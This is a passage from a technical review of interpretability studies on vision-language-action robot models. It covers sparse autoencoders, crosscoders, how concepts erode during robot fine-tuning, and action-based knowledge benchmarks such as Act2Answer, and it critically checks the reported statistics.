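| SmolVLA, action expert | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5, action network | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

In π0.5's expert, each of the 50 positions belongs to a different future action. If one position encodes a movement of +1 and another a movement of −1, their average is 0, and copying it back to both makes the arm stay still at both times. The averaged SAE still had an $R^2$ above 0.95, meaning it accounted for more than 95% of the variation in the averages it was trained to rebuild, but averaging had already removed the differences between positions. Allowing 128 active features instead of 32 helped the SAEs that kept positions separate, but no averaged SAE exceeded 13%.

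The large losses depend on replacing the whole activation. One can instead add only the change that an edit makes, $h + D(z_{\text{edited}} - z)$, so that everything the SAE missed stays in place. In single tests, this raised success with an averaged SAE from 0% to 73% in OpenVLA-OFT and from 2% to 82% in GR00T. It is a sensible way to steer, but it says much less about how complete the dictionary is. (The starting value of 2% for GR00T is also far below its average of 82.6% in the table, so this was not a typical case.)

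Swann and colleagues also trained their dictionaries on averaged activations. When Grant and colleagues put averaged reconstructions back into the PaliGemma part of π0.5, the robot failed every episode at layers 0 to 12. Swann and colleagues found their clearest features within that range, at layers 5 and 11. Their steering results stand, because they added directions to the original activations rather than replacing them. But their dictionaries must leave out information that π0.5 needs, probably including where things are in the image.

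Averaging over positions may lose more information about words than about anything else. In PaliGemma, the word "slowly" in an instruction takes up one of nearly 800 positions, most of which belong to images, so its vector makes up about one eighth of a percent of the average. Other positions may also contain the information, but a dictionary trained on the average is poorly suited to finding it.

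Another test by Grant and colleagues supports this concern. They replaced the instruction with filler words, then added back the difference that the real instruction makes in the model's language pathway. X-VLA then completed the intended task in 50 of 90 episodes. It succeeded in 54 episodes when this difference was added after an SAE with separate positions. With an SAE that averaged both the activations and the difference, it succeeded in 2, no better than with a random direction. In π0.5, a direction built from 32 features of an SAE with separate positions produced the intended task in 64 of 150 episodes, compared with 74 for the original direction. SAE features can therefore carry an instruction in a form the robot acts on, at least for tasks it already knows.

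Swann and colleagues also tried SAEs that kept the instruction's tokens separate but averaged each camera's image. One feature responded to nouns in the instruction but not to verbs or images. Another responded both to the word "pot" and to images of a lid being placed on a pot, though only in a narrow set of episodes. This approach yielded fewer than ten general features per layer, often with words like "the" and "and" at the top.

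### Discrete and continuous actions

For the original OpenVLA, which outputs action tokens, putting reconstructions back failed even with separate positions. Success was 0% at every layer except the last, although the SAEs had an $R^2$ of 0.87 to 0.96. OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs continuous numbers, still succeeded in 80.1% of episodes on average. (Grant and colleagues also give a figure of 99.2%, which is OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on one suite without any SAE, so the average is the safer number.)

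They attribute the gap to the choice of bins. A small error can make a different action token the most likely one, and because OpenVLA generates an action's seven tokens in sequence, one wrong token can affect the next. This can't be the whole explanation, because if the bins cover movements from −2 to +2 centimetres, neighbouring bins differ by less than 0.02 centimetres, which would hardly matter. The errors must often have led to distant bins or accumulated over the episode. OpenVLA-OFT also differs in other ways, such as predicting eight steps of movement at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of discrete actions.

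If OpenVLA fails an episode when its activations are replaced with the dictionary's reconstructions, the failure is not evidence that the dictionary lacks a concept. Researchers can still read the dictionary's features and steer the model by adding directions to the original activations.

### What a dictionary trained on robot data leaves out

Unlike token projection, an SAE can only find concepts that occur in its training data. If a concept has no feature in the dictionary, robot training may have destroyed it, or the recordings may not include a situation where the model uses it.

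The features that do appear could have come from either pre-training or robot training. Swann and colleagues tried to find out which by training an SAE on a version of SigLIP, the kind of image encoder π0.5 uses, that had not been trained on robot data. In one example episode, the SAE's features did not switch on and off with events such as grasps. They conclude that π0.5's interpretable features emerged during robot training rather than being inherited from the pretrained visual representations.

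This is reasonable evidence about the image encoder, SigLIP, but not about PaliGemma. The features are in the language model, several layers after SigLIP, and PaliGemma has those layers too. The obvious control is to give the original PaliGemma the same images and instructions and record the same layer. If a PaliGemma feature also activates whenever a gripper is above an object, robot training may only have connected an existing feature to movement.

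Training a second SAE on PaliGemma would not be enough, because its features would not match the first SAE's one to one. Feature 128 in one dictionary would be unrelated to feature 128 in the other, and one dictionary may split the other's "mug" feature into "white mug" and "red mug". *Beyond Task Success* (2026) has a similar problem when it compares VLAs with models that also predict future images. It compares how features behave over time, using measures that include Swann and colleagues' four. This can show that one model has more general features than another, but not that both have the same concept.

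### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for both models. It receives the activations $h_A$ of the source VLM and $h_B$ of the VLA for the same input, computes one shared set of feature activities $z$, and rebuilds both:

$$\hat h_A = D_A z + b_A, \qquad \hat h_B = D_B z + b_B$$

Every feature $i$ has one direction in each model, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$. Their lengths indicate where the feature exists:

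$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^B\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert}$$

A value near ½ means that both models have the feature, a value near 0 means that only the VLM has it, and a value near 1 means that only the VLA has it. Features near 0 are the most relevant to whether concepts survive, because robot training may have removed them.

Crosscoders tend to learn shared features. Suppose there is room for one more active feature. A shared feature would lower the error by 1 in each model, while a VLM-only feature would lower it by 1.5 in the VLM. Training favours the shared feature because it lowers the total error by 2. A concept lost in the action model may therefore never get a feature, which would make the models look more alike than they are. Delta-Crosscoder, a variant designed for this problem, gives extra weight to differences between the two models' activations.

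The opposite error, where a weakened concept looks lost, is also possible. Many crosscoders penalise the lengths of the directions instead of using TopK. If a feature's activity is fixed at 1 and a model contains the concept with strength $s$, training finds the length $d$ that minimises $(s - d)^2 + \lambda d$, which is $d = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a VLM with strength 1 gets a length of 0.8, while a VLA with strength 0.2 gets 0. Before calling a concept lost, researchers should check whether a linear probe can still detect it.

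A simpler method doesn't need a new dictionary. Khayatan and colleagues (2025) compare a multimodal model before and after fine-tuning by computing how far each concept has moved. For a set $S$ of examples that contain the concept, the shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\big(h_B(x) - h_A(x)\big)$$

Adding $\Delta$ to the concept's old vector gives an estimate of its new one. For robot models, one would also have to check that concepts stay distinct. Suppose "mug" is $(1, 0)$ and "bowl" is $(0, 1)$ in the VLM, and both are $(2, 2)$ in the VLA. The shifts $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$ predict the new vectors exactly, but the VLA's vectors no longer distinguish a mug from a bowl.

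Researchers have applied such comparisons to other steps of training. For example, MMDiff compares a language model with the VLM built from it. There appears to be no published crosscoder or concept-shift analysis of a VLM and the VLA built from it. Grant and colleagues compared OpenVLA with OpenVLA-OFT on identical images. The cosine similarity of the two models' average activations, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was above 0.999 in layers 1 to 15 and fell to between 0.917 and 0.938 in the last layer. However, both are robot models, so the comparison doesn't cover the change from VLM to VLA. Averages can also be nearly identical even if individual concepts have changed.

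OpenVLA and Prismatic would be a good pair for a first crosscoder, since they have the same design and OpenVLA's robot data is public. The inputs should include ordinary photographs and captions as well as robot recordings. Otherwise the crosscoder would miss the same concepts as the SAEs, and would have no feature for a stop sign, for example, in either model.

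## Tracking how internal representations change during robot training

Two studies measured activations before and after robot training, and both report that the organisation of concepts deteriorates. Kachaev and colleagues compared OpenVLA with VLMs. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations*, followed π0 through 30,000 steps of further training. Only one of their activation measurements compares a source VLM with the VLA built from it, and it is a visualisation with no numerical result.

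### Cups, bottles and knives

Kachaev and colleagues showed each model photographs of cups, bottles and knives from COCO, a standard image collection, and asked questions such as "Do you see cup?". They recorded the vector at the object's name in several layers and plotted these vectors in two dimensions. The three objects formed separate clusters in the middle layers of Prismatic, OpenVLA's source VLM, and of Qwen2.5-VL, another VLM. In OpenVLA the clusters overlapped, which the researchers call representation collapse.

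They made the plots with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbours together. For two activation vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, it first computes how likely $i$ would be to pick $j$ as a neighbour:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The method sets the width $\sigma_i$ for each point so that the point has roughly a chosen number of neighbours, here 30. It then moves dots on a plane until their distances give similar neighbour probabilities. Because the method uses the total distance between vectors, a difference in only a few dimensions can disappear in the plot.

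If robot training made OpenVLA's activations more sensitive to where things are in the image, the clusters for different words could overlap in a t-SNE plot even if a linear probe could still tell the words apart just as well. Suppose an activation vector has 1,001 entries. The first depends on the word and is near 0 for "cup" and near 2 for "knife", with a standard deviation of 0.25. The other thousand depend on the photograph, and each has a standard deviation of 1. A linear probe that uses only the first entry, with a threshold of 1, makes about one mistake in 30,000. But the squared distance between two vectors is about 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 90, and a difference in the word adds only 4. The nearest neighbours of a "cup" vector are therefore "knife" vectors almost as often as "cup" vectors, and t-SNE mixes the two.

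The separate clusters in Prismatic are also ambiguous. At the position of the word "cup", the residual stream starts out as the embedding of "cup". If each question named the object in its photograph, as the description suggests, the clusters might reflect the three words in the questions and have little to do with the images. Also asking "Do you see knife?" about photographs of cups would test this.

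Kachaev and colleagues made the comparison fair by using the same settings and random seed for all models, but they give no measure of overlap. In their appendix, they call the plots "illustrative only" and refer readers to a linear probe for quantitative conclusions. The probe sorts photographs into 100 categories using OpenVLA's image features. Its accuracy was 79.88% with the released OpenVLA and 77.48% after further fine-tuning on simulated robot tasks. They give no result for Prismatic, so the probe can't be used to measure the effect of the first round of robot training. The loss of 2.4 percentage points came from a second round, and it is much milder than the word "collapse" suggests.

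### Attention to the named object

The second observation concerns attention. For a single attention head, the output at one position is

$$a = \sum_j \alpha_j\, V x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $V$ is a weight matrix, and the attention weights $\alpha_j$ add up to one. An attention map colours each patch of the image by its weight. With the question "Do you see plate?", Kachaev and colleagues show maps in which Qwen2.5-VL puts its weight on the plate, while fine-tuned OpenVLA spreads it over the background and other objects. They describe this as an attention sink, meaning that weight gathers at positions with little relevant content.

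These maps don't include Prismatic, the VLM that OpenVLA was fine-tuned from. Qwen2.5-VL has a different image encoder, language model and training data, so OpenVLA's diffuse attention may come from Prismatic rather than from fine-tuning. Kachaev and colleagues list the attention sink among the changes that fine-tuning causes relative to a VLA's initial VLM, but their maps can't support that part of the claim. The maps can support a comparison between two fine-tuned versions of OpenVLA, where the version trained with the additional loss described below showed sharper attention.

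Diffuse attention weights also don't prove that the information is missing, because a patch's contribution depends on $V x_j$ too. If the plate has a weight of 0.1 and its $V x_j$ has length 10, it contributes a vector of length 1. A background with a weight of 0.9 and a $V x_j$ of length 0.5 contributes a vector of length 0.45.

### Retrieving the instruction from π0's activations

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned all of π0's weights on LIBERO, which has 40 tasks with 50 demonstrations each, and saved a checkpoint every 5,000 steps. For the starting model and each checkpoint, they recorded the activations in layer 10 of 18 at the positions where the model computes actions, and averaged them over those positions. They then measured how well one can tell from this average which instruction the robot was following.

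To compare activations with sentences, they used the text encoder of Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a separate model that turns each instruction into a vector. Two small networks, called projection heads, map the activation and the instruction vector into a common space of 512 dimensions. Let $a_n$ and $t_n$ be the results for the $n$-th pair in a batch of $B$. The heads learn to minimise

$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B} \log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(a_n, t_n)/\tau)}{\sum_{m}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(a_n, t_m)/\tau)}$$

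averaged with the same expression in the other direction, from instruction to activation. Here sim is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a scale factor. The loss is low if each activation is much closer to its own instruction than to the others in the batch. π0 and the text encoder stay frozen while the heads learn.

The heads train on eight tasks from each of LIBERO's four suites and are tested on the other two tasks in each suite. The score is the share of cases in which the closest match is correct. The test tasks are new to the heads, though π0 itself trained on them, so the score depends on how the tasks are arranged relative to one another.

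As a toy example, suppose the instruction vectors are $(0,0)$ for "bowl on stove", $(0,1)$ for "bowl on plate", $(1,0)$ for "mug on stove" and $(1,1)$ for "mug on plate". If the activations are exactly twice these vectors, heads trained on the first three tasks learn to halve activations, and the fourth activation, $(2,2)$, is mapped to the correct instruction, $(1,1)$. Suppose fine-tuning then moves the fourth activation to $(-2,-2)$. The four tasks are still distinct, but halving gives $(-1,-1)$, whose nearest instruction is "bowl on stove". A falling score can therefore mean that the model still separates every task but has lost what "mug on plate" has in common with the others, which would be a serious loss for a robot that must carry out new combinations.

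The score started at 62.74%, dropped sharply early in fine-tuning, partly recovered, and declined again late in training. Xu and colleagues retrained the heads at every checkpoint, so a rotation of the activations alone can't explain the drop. This makes the result considerably stronger evidence than the t-SNE plots.

It is hard to judge how good 62.74% is because the paper doesn't state how many instructions the heads had to choose from. Guessing would give 12.5% if the choice was among all eight test tasks, but 50% if it was between the two test tasks of one suite. In the second case, the starting model would have been only moderately better than chance.

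### Whose structure eroded

Xu and colleagues almost certainly start from the robot-trained π0, although they call it "the pretrained backbone" and describe the structure as inherited from pre-training, which sounds like PaliGemma. They say that they apply their method only when fine-tuning pretrained VLAs. The activations come from action positions, which PaliGemma doesn't have, and each has 1,024 entries, whereas PaliGemma's have 2,048. They therefore very probably took the measurement in π0's action expert, a network that isn't part of PaliGemma.

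π0 had already trained on a large robot dataset before the first measurement, so the measurements don't capture anything PaliGemma lost in that training or anything the training added. The action expert receives information from PaliGemma's layers, so part of the structure may have come from there indirectly. But the drop mainly shows that a robot model trained on broad data becomes less well organised when it specialises in 40 simulated tasks.

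It may even be mildly encouraging about the first stage. If the choice was among eight instructions, the arrangement of activations in a network trained to produce movements matched an independent text encoder far better than chance.

### The correlation with success on altered tasks

Xu and colleagues also measured task success at the six checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 30,000. Success on LIBERO rose almost continuously, even while the retrieval score was falling. LIBERO-Pro alters the LIBERO tasks, for example by rephrasing instructions or swapping objects. Success on it rose and then fell, much as the retrieval score did.

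They summarise this with Spearman's rank correlation. Rank the $n$ checkpoints by retrieval score and again by success, and let $d$ be the difference between a checkpoint's two ranks. Then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For six checkpoints without ties, Spearman's $\rho$ is $1 - \sum d^2/35$. If the two rankings differ only by one swapped pair of neighbouring ranks, $\sum d^2 = 2$ and $\rho = 0.943$. The text gives 0.964, which is impossible for six checkpoints without ties but correct for one such swap among seven. Since the paper reports success for only six, 0.943 is probably the right figure.

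Six checkpoints can be ranked in 720 ways. One matches the retrieval ranking exactly and five differ from it by a single swap of neighbouring ranks, so a random ranking would agree at least this closely in 6 of 720 cases, or 0.8%.

That calculation treats every ranking as equally likely, but successive checkpoints come from the same training run and resemble each other. Suppose instead that each curve must rise to a single peak and then fall, with the peak anywhere, including at either end. Only 32 rankings have this shape, and two of them chosen at random have a 1 in 8 chance of a correlation of at least 0.943. Under this assumption, the agreement is interesting but not surprising. Several independent training runs with peaks at different times would be much better evidence than more checkpoints from one run.

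The six checkpoints also exclude the starting model, so they miss the largest change. The starting model has the highest retrieval score but has not yet learned LIBERO's tasks. If it failed them all, including it as a seventh checkpoint would lower the correlation to about 0.2. Excluding it is reasonable, since how well a robot generalises can't be measured on a task it can't do. But the correlation then covers only the partial recovery and the late decline, and overfitting to the demonstrations could cause that decline in both curves.

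Xu and colleagues also found that, in the model from step 30,000, activations were more similar to the instruction during successful attempts than during failed ones. Differences in task difficulty could produce this pattern. The failure itself could also produce it, because a robot that has knocked over a bowl sees scenes unlike those in its training. Comparing only the first moments of attempts at the same task would remove most of both effects.

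### Tying activations to a frozen encoder

To try to prevent the damage, both groups added a term to the training loss that keeps the model's activations close to the output of a frozen network, and reported that their robots performed better.

Kachaev and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA on 1,400 simulated demonstrations. At layer 16, a small projector network $P$ maps the activation $h_j$ of each image patch to the size used by C-RADIOv3, a pretrained image encoder, whose vector for the same patch is $z_j$. The total loss for $k$ patches is

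$$L = L_{\text{action}} - \frac{0.2}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{sim}\big(P(h_j), z_j\big)$$

The projector works best when it stays frozen. If it is trained, it may adapt to the activations and leave OpenVLA unchanged. With this loss, the success rate rose in 12 of 13 altered test conditions. It rose from 49% to 61% with unfamiliar objects to pick up, and from 74% to 83% with reworded instructions. The largest gain, from 43% to 58%, was in the test that changed the objects' positions, which has little to do with concepts.

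Xu and colleagues tie the activations at the action positions to the instruction instead. Their frozen encoder is the text part of EgoHOD, a model trained on videos of hands handling objects, and they use the same kind of loss as in their probe. Matching an instruction rewards activations that ignore physical detail, but moving an arm requires that detail. They therefore split each activation into a shared part, which has to match the instruction, and a private part, which doesn't. All the added networks disappear after training. Their success rates, with the spread over three training runs where they report one, are:

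| Model and test | Standard training | With the added loss |
|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 88.5 ± 1.5% | 90.8 ± 1.2% |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 36.1 ± 3.9% | 43.8 ± 3.1% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | 43.1 ± 3.7% | 50.3 ± 2.6% |
| GR00T N1.6, SimplerEnv | 59.7 ± 3.2% | 65.3 ± 2.2% |
| π0, physical robot, familiar tasks | 51.3% | 70.0% |
| π0, physical robot, altered tasks | 49.5% | 71.0% |

The gain on the physical robot is large, but part of it comes from better general skill. The altered tasks are all variants of picking up fruit, and success on the unaltered task also rose, from 75% to 92.5%. The standard robot's success rate on the altered tasks was 66% of its rate on the unaltered task, compared with 77% for the other robot.

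The results for GR00T are the clearest reason to doubt that the added loss brought the VLM's concepts back. GR00T's vision-language part was frozen in both versions, so it could not have lost or recovered concepts during this training, yet success still rose by nearly 6 points. Xu and colleagues also tried a version for SpatialVLA that uses no outside encoder and only pulls together activations from the same task. This also helped, but much less than EgoHOD did, so the outside encoder contributes something beyond grouping by task.

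Training OpenVLA with the added loss evidently gave it something from C-RADIOv3 that it didn't have before. If the benefit came from restoring what Prismatic had, DINOv2 and SigLIP should be good targets, because Prismatic's image encoder combines them. Both did worse than C-RADIOv3, which is not part of Prismatic. In tests with unfamiliar objects and instructions, Kachaev and colleagues report an average of 61% for C-RADIOv3, 57% for DINOv2 and 54% for SigLIP, against 53% without any target. (Their detailed results for SigLIP average only 40%, so one of the two figures must be wrong.) In the linear probe on photographs, OpenVLA with the added loss reached 82.13%, above the 79.88% of the model from which this training started.

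Repeating the retrieval test on the π0 model trained with the added loss would be the obvious check, but Xu and colleagues show only t-SNE plots for that model, in which the tasks form clusters again. The added loss directly trains the model to keep tasks apart, so clusters are expected even if the model learned them entirely from EgoHOD.

Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing survival by choosing a different target. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, they keep a frozen copy of the source VLM and penalise the squared difference between its activations and the VLA's at every layer and every image and text position. They use no projector, so the VLA's activations have to stay in the source VLM's coordinates. They also tested what remained by asking questions about photographs from GQA, a dataset covering objects,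 their properties and their locations. Under standard training, a small model built on a 0.5-billion-parameter VLM lost 94% of its accuracy within 10,000 steps. It kept roughly 65% with their full method, which also trains the model to name the direction of movement.

This is direct evidence that a model can lose most of the source VLM's ability to give usable answers, and that training can protect some of that ability. But the drop in accuracy probably overstates the loss of concepts. A model that has lost 94% of its accuracy answers at most 6% of questions correctly. Always answering "yes" would probably do better, because many GQA questions have the answer "yes" or "no", so the model must often have failed to produce a sensible answer. A linear probe could show whether the objects and their properties were still decodable.

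### How token lists can stay the same while activations change

Häon and colleagues found similar rates of semantic neurons in PaliGemma and π0-FAST, which seems to conflict with these reports of erosion. The studies looked at different things in different models:

| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Token lists from the weights | PaliGemma | π0-FAST |
| Clusters of object names | Prismatic | OpenVLA |
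| Attention maps | Qwen2.5-VL, not the source | fine-tuned OpenVLA |
| Probe on photographs | OpenVLA | OpenVLA after more training |
| Instruction retrieval | robot-trained π0 | π0 after LIBERO training |

Both findings could be true of a single model. Token lists depend only on the weights, and many tiny changes in the weights can add up to a large change in an activation.

Suppose that each of the 16,384 feed-forward neurons in one of PaliGemma's layers has an activity of 1 and a value vector of length 1 in a random direction. The vectors mostly cancel, and their sum has a length of about $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$. If training then moves every value vector by 1/128 of its length, all in the same direction, the sum changes by $16{,}384/128 = 128$, as much as its original length. Each value vector has moved by less than 1%, so nearly all the token lists would look the same, but the layer's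 output for this input is very different, and every later layer receives the result.

This is an extreme case, because real neurons are not all equally active and training doesn't push them all in the same direction. But action fine-tuning may well produce a milder version, because robot recordings resemble each other. They keep activating the same neurons, whose value vectors then receive similar updates.

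Researchers could test whether this happens by applying both methods to the same model during training. π0-FAST would suit this well because it is known to start from PaliGemma and it outputs tokens. At each checkpoint, researchers would compare every neuron's token list with PaliGemma's and run the retrieval test on the language model's activations at the image and instruction positions. PaliGemma has those positions too, so testing it could provide the starting value missing from the π0 experiment.

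## Testing knowledge by having the robot answer through action

The direct way to test whether a robot can use a concept is to give it a task that requires that concept, but a failure can have several causes. A robot told to put a carrot on the yield sign may not see the sign clearly enough to recognise it, may lack the concept of a yield sign, or may identify the sign correctly but drop the carrot.

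Suppose there are two signs on the table. Robot A gets the carrot onto a sign in 60% of its attempts, always onto the right one. Robot B gets the carrot onto a sign every time, but onto the right one only 60% of the time. Both have a success rate of 60%, although A distinguishes the signs perfectly and B does little better than chance.

Asking the robot model questions in text would avoid errors in arm control, but a wrong answer may only mean that the model no longer writes sensible text, as with the GQA questions. A model that can still write "yield" also may not act on that knowledge. VL-Think and its successor, Act2Answer, therefore still require the model to move the arm, but they make the movement so easy that most failures should come from choosing the wrong target.

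### VL-Think

Kachaev and colleagues built VL-Think to accompany their cluster plots and attention maps. In it, a simulated WidowX arm picks up a carrot and puts it on one of several boards with pictures. The carrot always starts where the arm can grasp it reliably. The instruction names one of the pictures, which may be a colour, a shape, an arrow, an odd or even number, a weather icon, a traffic sign, a laundry symbol or a public-information sign such as "no dogs allowed".

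A VLM has no arm, so the researchers showed it the first image of each episode. They asked whether it saw the named board and, if so, whether the board was on the left, in the centre or on the right. These are the success rates of OpenVLA and its source VLM:

| Task | Prismatic | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 69% | 69% |
| Odd or even number | 45% | 43% |
| Laundry symbols | 37% | 30% |
| Shape | 59% | 40% |
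| Traffic signs | 48% | 29% |
| Arrows | 47% | 26% |
| Weather icons | 62% | 32% |
| Public-information signs | 62% | 24% |

Kachaev and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA lost knowledge of the domains that robot recordings don't cover, and kept its knowledge of colour because colour is useful for control. The results fit this explanation. If there were three boards, as the answer options suggest, choosing at random would succeed a third of the time. OpenVLA scored below that in five of the eight tasks. Prismatic scored barely above it for laundry symbols, so OpenVLA had little knowledge of those to lose.

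The paper describes this OpenVLA in one place as the direct counterpart of Prismatic and in another as a model that has had standard further fine-tuning. Some of the gap may therefore come from a second round of robot training. The version trained to match C-RADIOv3's image features scored 82% on colour and 48% on shape, but was within 6 points of the other OpenVLA on the remaining six tasks.

### Act2Answer

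*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to questions from five existing test collections, including VL-Think. In Act2Answer, the arm puts a cube on one of two pictures, following instructions such as "Put the cube on the more smiling person" and "Put the cube on the picture of sheep". The researchers used a language model to shorten the original questions and then edited the results by hand. They also removed pictures with details too small for a robot model to detect.

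There are 1,720 questions in 12 categories. The robot gets each one twice, with the pictures swapped the second time, which makes 3,440 episodes. If $p$ is the final position of the cube and $p^+$ the centre of the correct picture, the robot succeeds when

$$\lVert p - p^+\rVert \le \epsilon$$

for a fixed distance $\epsilon$. A cube on the wrong picture is a failure, and so is a cube on the bare table.

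Swapping the pictures was necessary because InternVLA-M1, one of the tested models, chose the correct traffic sign 87% of the time in one layout and 20% in the other. If only the first layout had been tested, the model might have appeared to recognize traffic signs well. A robot that always goes to the same side averages 50% across the two layouts, so a score of 50% shows that the robot didn't use the concept, but the model may still contain it.

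To decide which scores differ from guessing, the researchers put a band around 50% with the half-width

$$\Delta = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \cdot 0.5}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of episodes. Most categories have 300 episodes, so $\Delta$ is 5.7 percentage points. The celebrity category has 140, and $\Delta$ is 8.3 points. Since the two layouts of a question aren't independent, the researchers also suggest counting only the 150 different questions, which widens the usual band to 8 points.

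### Results by category

Apart from some extra versions of OpenVLA, the robot models were the released ones, with no training on the task. The table shows Prismatic, OpenVLA, π0 and Magma, a model whose training combined robot data with image-and-text data:

| Category | Prismatic | OpenVLA | π0 | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 96% | 89% | 86% | 89% |
| Shape | 85% | 64% | 49% | 81% |
| Symmetry | 67% | 45% | 46% | 37% |
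| Attributes | 59% | 51% | 50% | 63% |
| State of objects | 61% | 49% | 48% | 59% |
| Counting | 52% | 48% | 50% | 51% |
| Emotion | 82% | 48% | 51% | 72% |
| Time on clocks | 96% | 49% | 48% | 77% |
| Traffic signs | 76% | 46% | 48% | 80% |
| Public-information signs | 75% | 49% | 46% | 88% |
| Celebrities | 99% | 50% | 38% | 94% |
| Plants and animals | 82% | 52% | 45% | 77% |

OpenVLA could act on colours and to some extent on shapes, but it was at or near chance in the other ten categories. π0 managed only colours. π0's average over the 12 categories is 50.4%, although it scores 94% on LIBERO. (The project page of *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* gives π0 8% on a scale where guessing is 0 and perfection 100, but an average of 50.4% would be 0.8%.)

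Not all of OpenVLA's failures are evidence of knowledge lost in robot training. Prismatic itself was at chance in counting, and even the best of the nine VLMs reached only 65%. The gap between Prismatic and OpenVLA is most striking for celebrities and clocks, where Prismatic was almost perfect and OpenVLA did no better than guessing.

Kachaev and colleagues say that no robot model was above chance on symmetry. Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 scored 58%, which is outside the 5.7-point band but inside the stricter, wider one. An isolated score of this size deserves little weight, because the released robot models other than Magma have 60 category scores in total, and if all of these models were guessing, one or two scores would exceed the 5.7-point band by luck.

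### Missing the pictures or choosing the wrong one

A cube that ends up on the bare table counts as a failure, so a low score can still reflect poor movement as well as missing knowledge. The colour scores limit how much poor movement can explain. OpenVLA put the cube on the right colour in 89% of episodes, so it reached one of the two pictures at least that often. If it reached a picture equally often in other categories but chose between them at random, it would score between 44.5% and 50%. Its scores of 46% for traffic signs and 50% for celebrities both fall in that range.

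The same arithmetic casts doubt on the researchers' suggestion that fine-tuning on a small pick-and-place dataset may reduce a model's general knowledge. After such fine-tuning, OpenVLA's score fell from 89% to 82% on colour, from 49% to 44% on the state of objects and from 48% to 41% on emotion. But OpenVLA was already guessing about states and emotions before the fine-tuning. A robot that reaches a picture 82% of the time and chooses between two at random would score 41%, so the arm may just have missed more often.

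Magma's 37% on symmetry is lower than guessing would give, even allowing for episodes in which it reached neither picture. It must have reached a picture in at least 94% of the celebrity episodes, and if it did so equally often in the symmetry episodes, guessing would give at least 47%. Magma probably chose the wrong picture more often than the right one, which would mean that it could tell the two apart but misunderstood the instruction.

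Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSemanticBench*, measure misses directly. Their robots pick up one of four or ten lettered blocks to answer a question on arithmetic or general knowledge. If $T$ is the share of episodes with the correct block, $G$ the share in which the robot grasps any block, and $N$ the number of blocks, the score is

$$\frac{T/G - 1/N}{1 - 1/N}$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect choice. Unlike Act2Answer, this test comes after training on demonstrations of the task, with different questions. On arithmetic with four blocks, π0.5 chose correctly in 32.8% of episodes and had a score of 0.113. These numbers imply that it grasped a block 98% of the time and that a third of those blocks were correct, somewhat better than the 25% expected from guessing. Most other models averaged near or below zero.

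The scores far below zero need another explanation, because the benchmark shuffles the answers and positions, so a robot that ignores the question should score about 0. GO1, another of the tested models, scored −0.33 on general knowledge with four blocks, with a success rate of 0.2%. It must have grasped a block in about 80% of episodes, yet it succeeded far less often than a robot choosing blocks at random would. Yu and colleagues define success in one place as grasping the right block and in another as moving it into the answer zone. If they counted only blocks that reached the zone, a robot that drops its blocks would score below zero regardless of what it knows.

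The arithmetic questions also require more than a concept from pre-training. A language model can write out the steps of a word problem, whereas most robot models must output a movement directly. But Yu and colleagues report that models trained to reason in text first did not reliably close the gap.

### Is the comparison with the source model fair?

OpenVLA and Prismatic were tested differently. OpenVLA was instructed to move a cube, while Prismatic was asked in text whether it saw the named picture and on which side. To test the effect of wording, Kachaev and colleagues gave four VLMs an instruction like the robot's, "Put cube on" followed by the object's name, with left and right as possible answers. Averaged over the 12 categories, this lowered scores by 2 to 12 points, depending on the model. Qwen3-8B's score on emotion fell from 86% to 55%.

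Prismatic wasn't one of the four models. Its average lead over OpenVLA is 24 points, so wording could explain a substantial part of the gap but probably not all of it. The 49-point gap for celebrities is also larger than any drop that wording caused in these tests. Prismatic should be retested with the robot's instruction.

The comparison can't show what π0 lost in robot training, because PaliGemma, its source VLM, scored between 47% and 53% in every category. PaliGemma surely knows colours, given its training, so it probably scored 47% on them because it couldn't handle the question format. Taken literally, the results would mean that robot training taught π0 colours, raising its score from 47% to 86%. π0's 48% on clocks could be due to forgetting or to PaliGemma never having learned to read clocks. A better baseline might be to have PaliGemma locate the named picture with its position tokens,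 since it learned to find objects that way.

The appearance of the scene also affects the scores. Making the pictures 40% larger lowered OpenVLA's score on colour from 89% to 71% and π0's from 86% to 67%, while Magma's rose slightly. A change in picture size can hardly have removed the two models' knowledge of colour, so OpenVLA's 7-point deficit on colour relative to Prismatic is no evidence of a lost concept either. Different textures and lighting changed most scores by only a few points, though darkness lowered Magma's score on emotion from 72% to 64%.

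These checks covered three robot models and four categories, none of them traffic signs or celebrities. OpenVLA and π0 stayed near chance on emotion and attributes in every setting, so a single unlucky choice of lighting or picture size is unlikely to explain their results. They may still have a general difficulty with seeing what is in the pictures. *VLM4VLA* (2026) lends some support to this possibility, since it identifies the visual part of VLMs, rather than the language part, as the main bottleneck when they become robot models.

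### What Magma's lead shows

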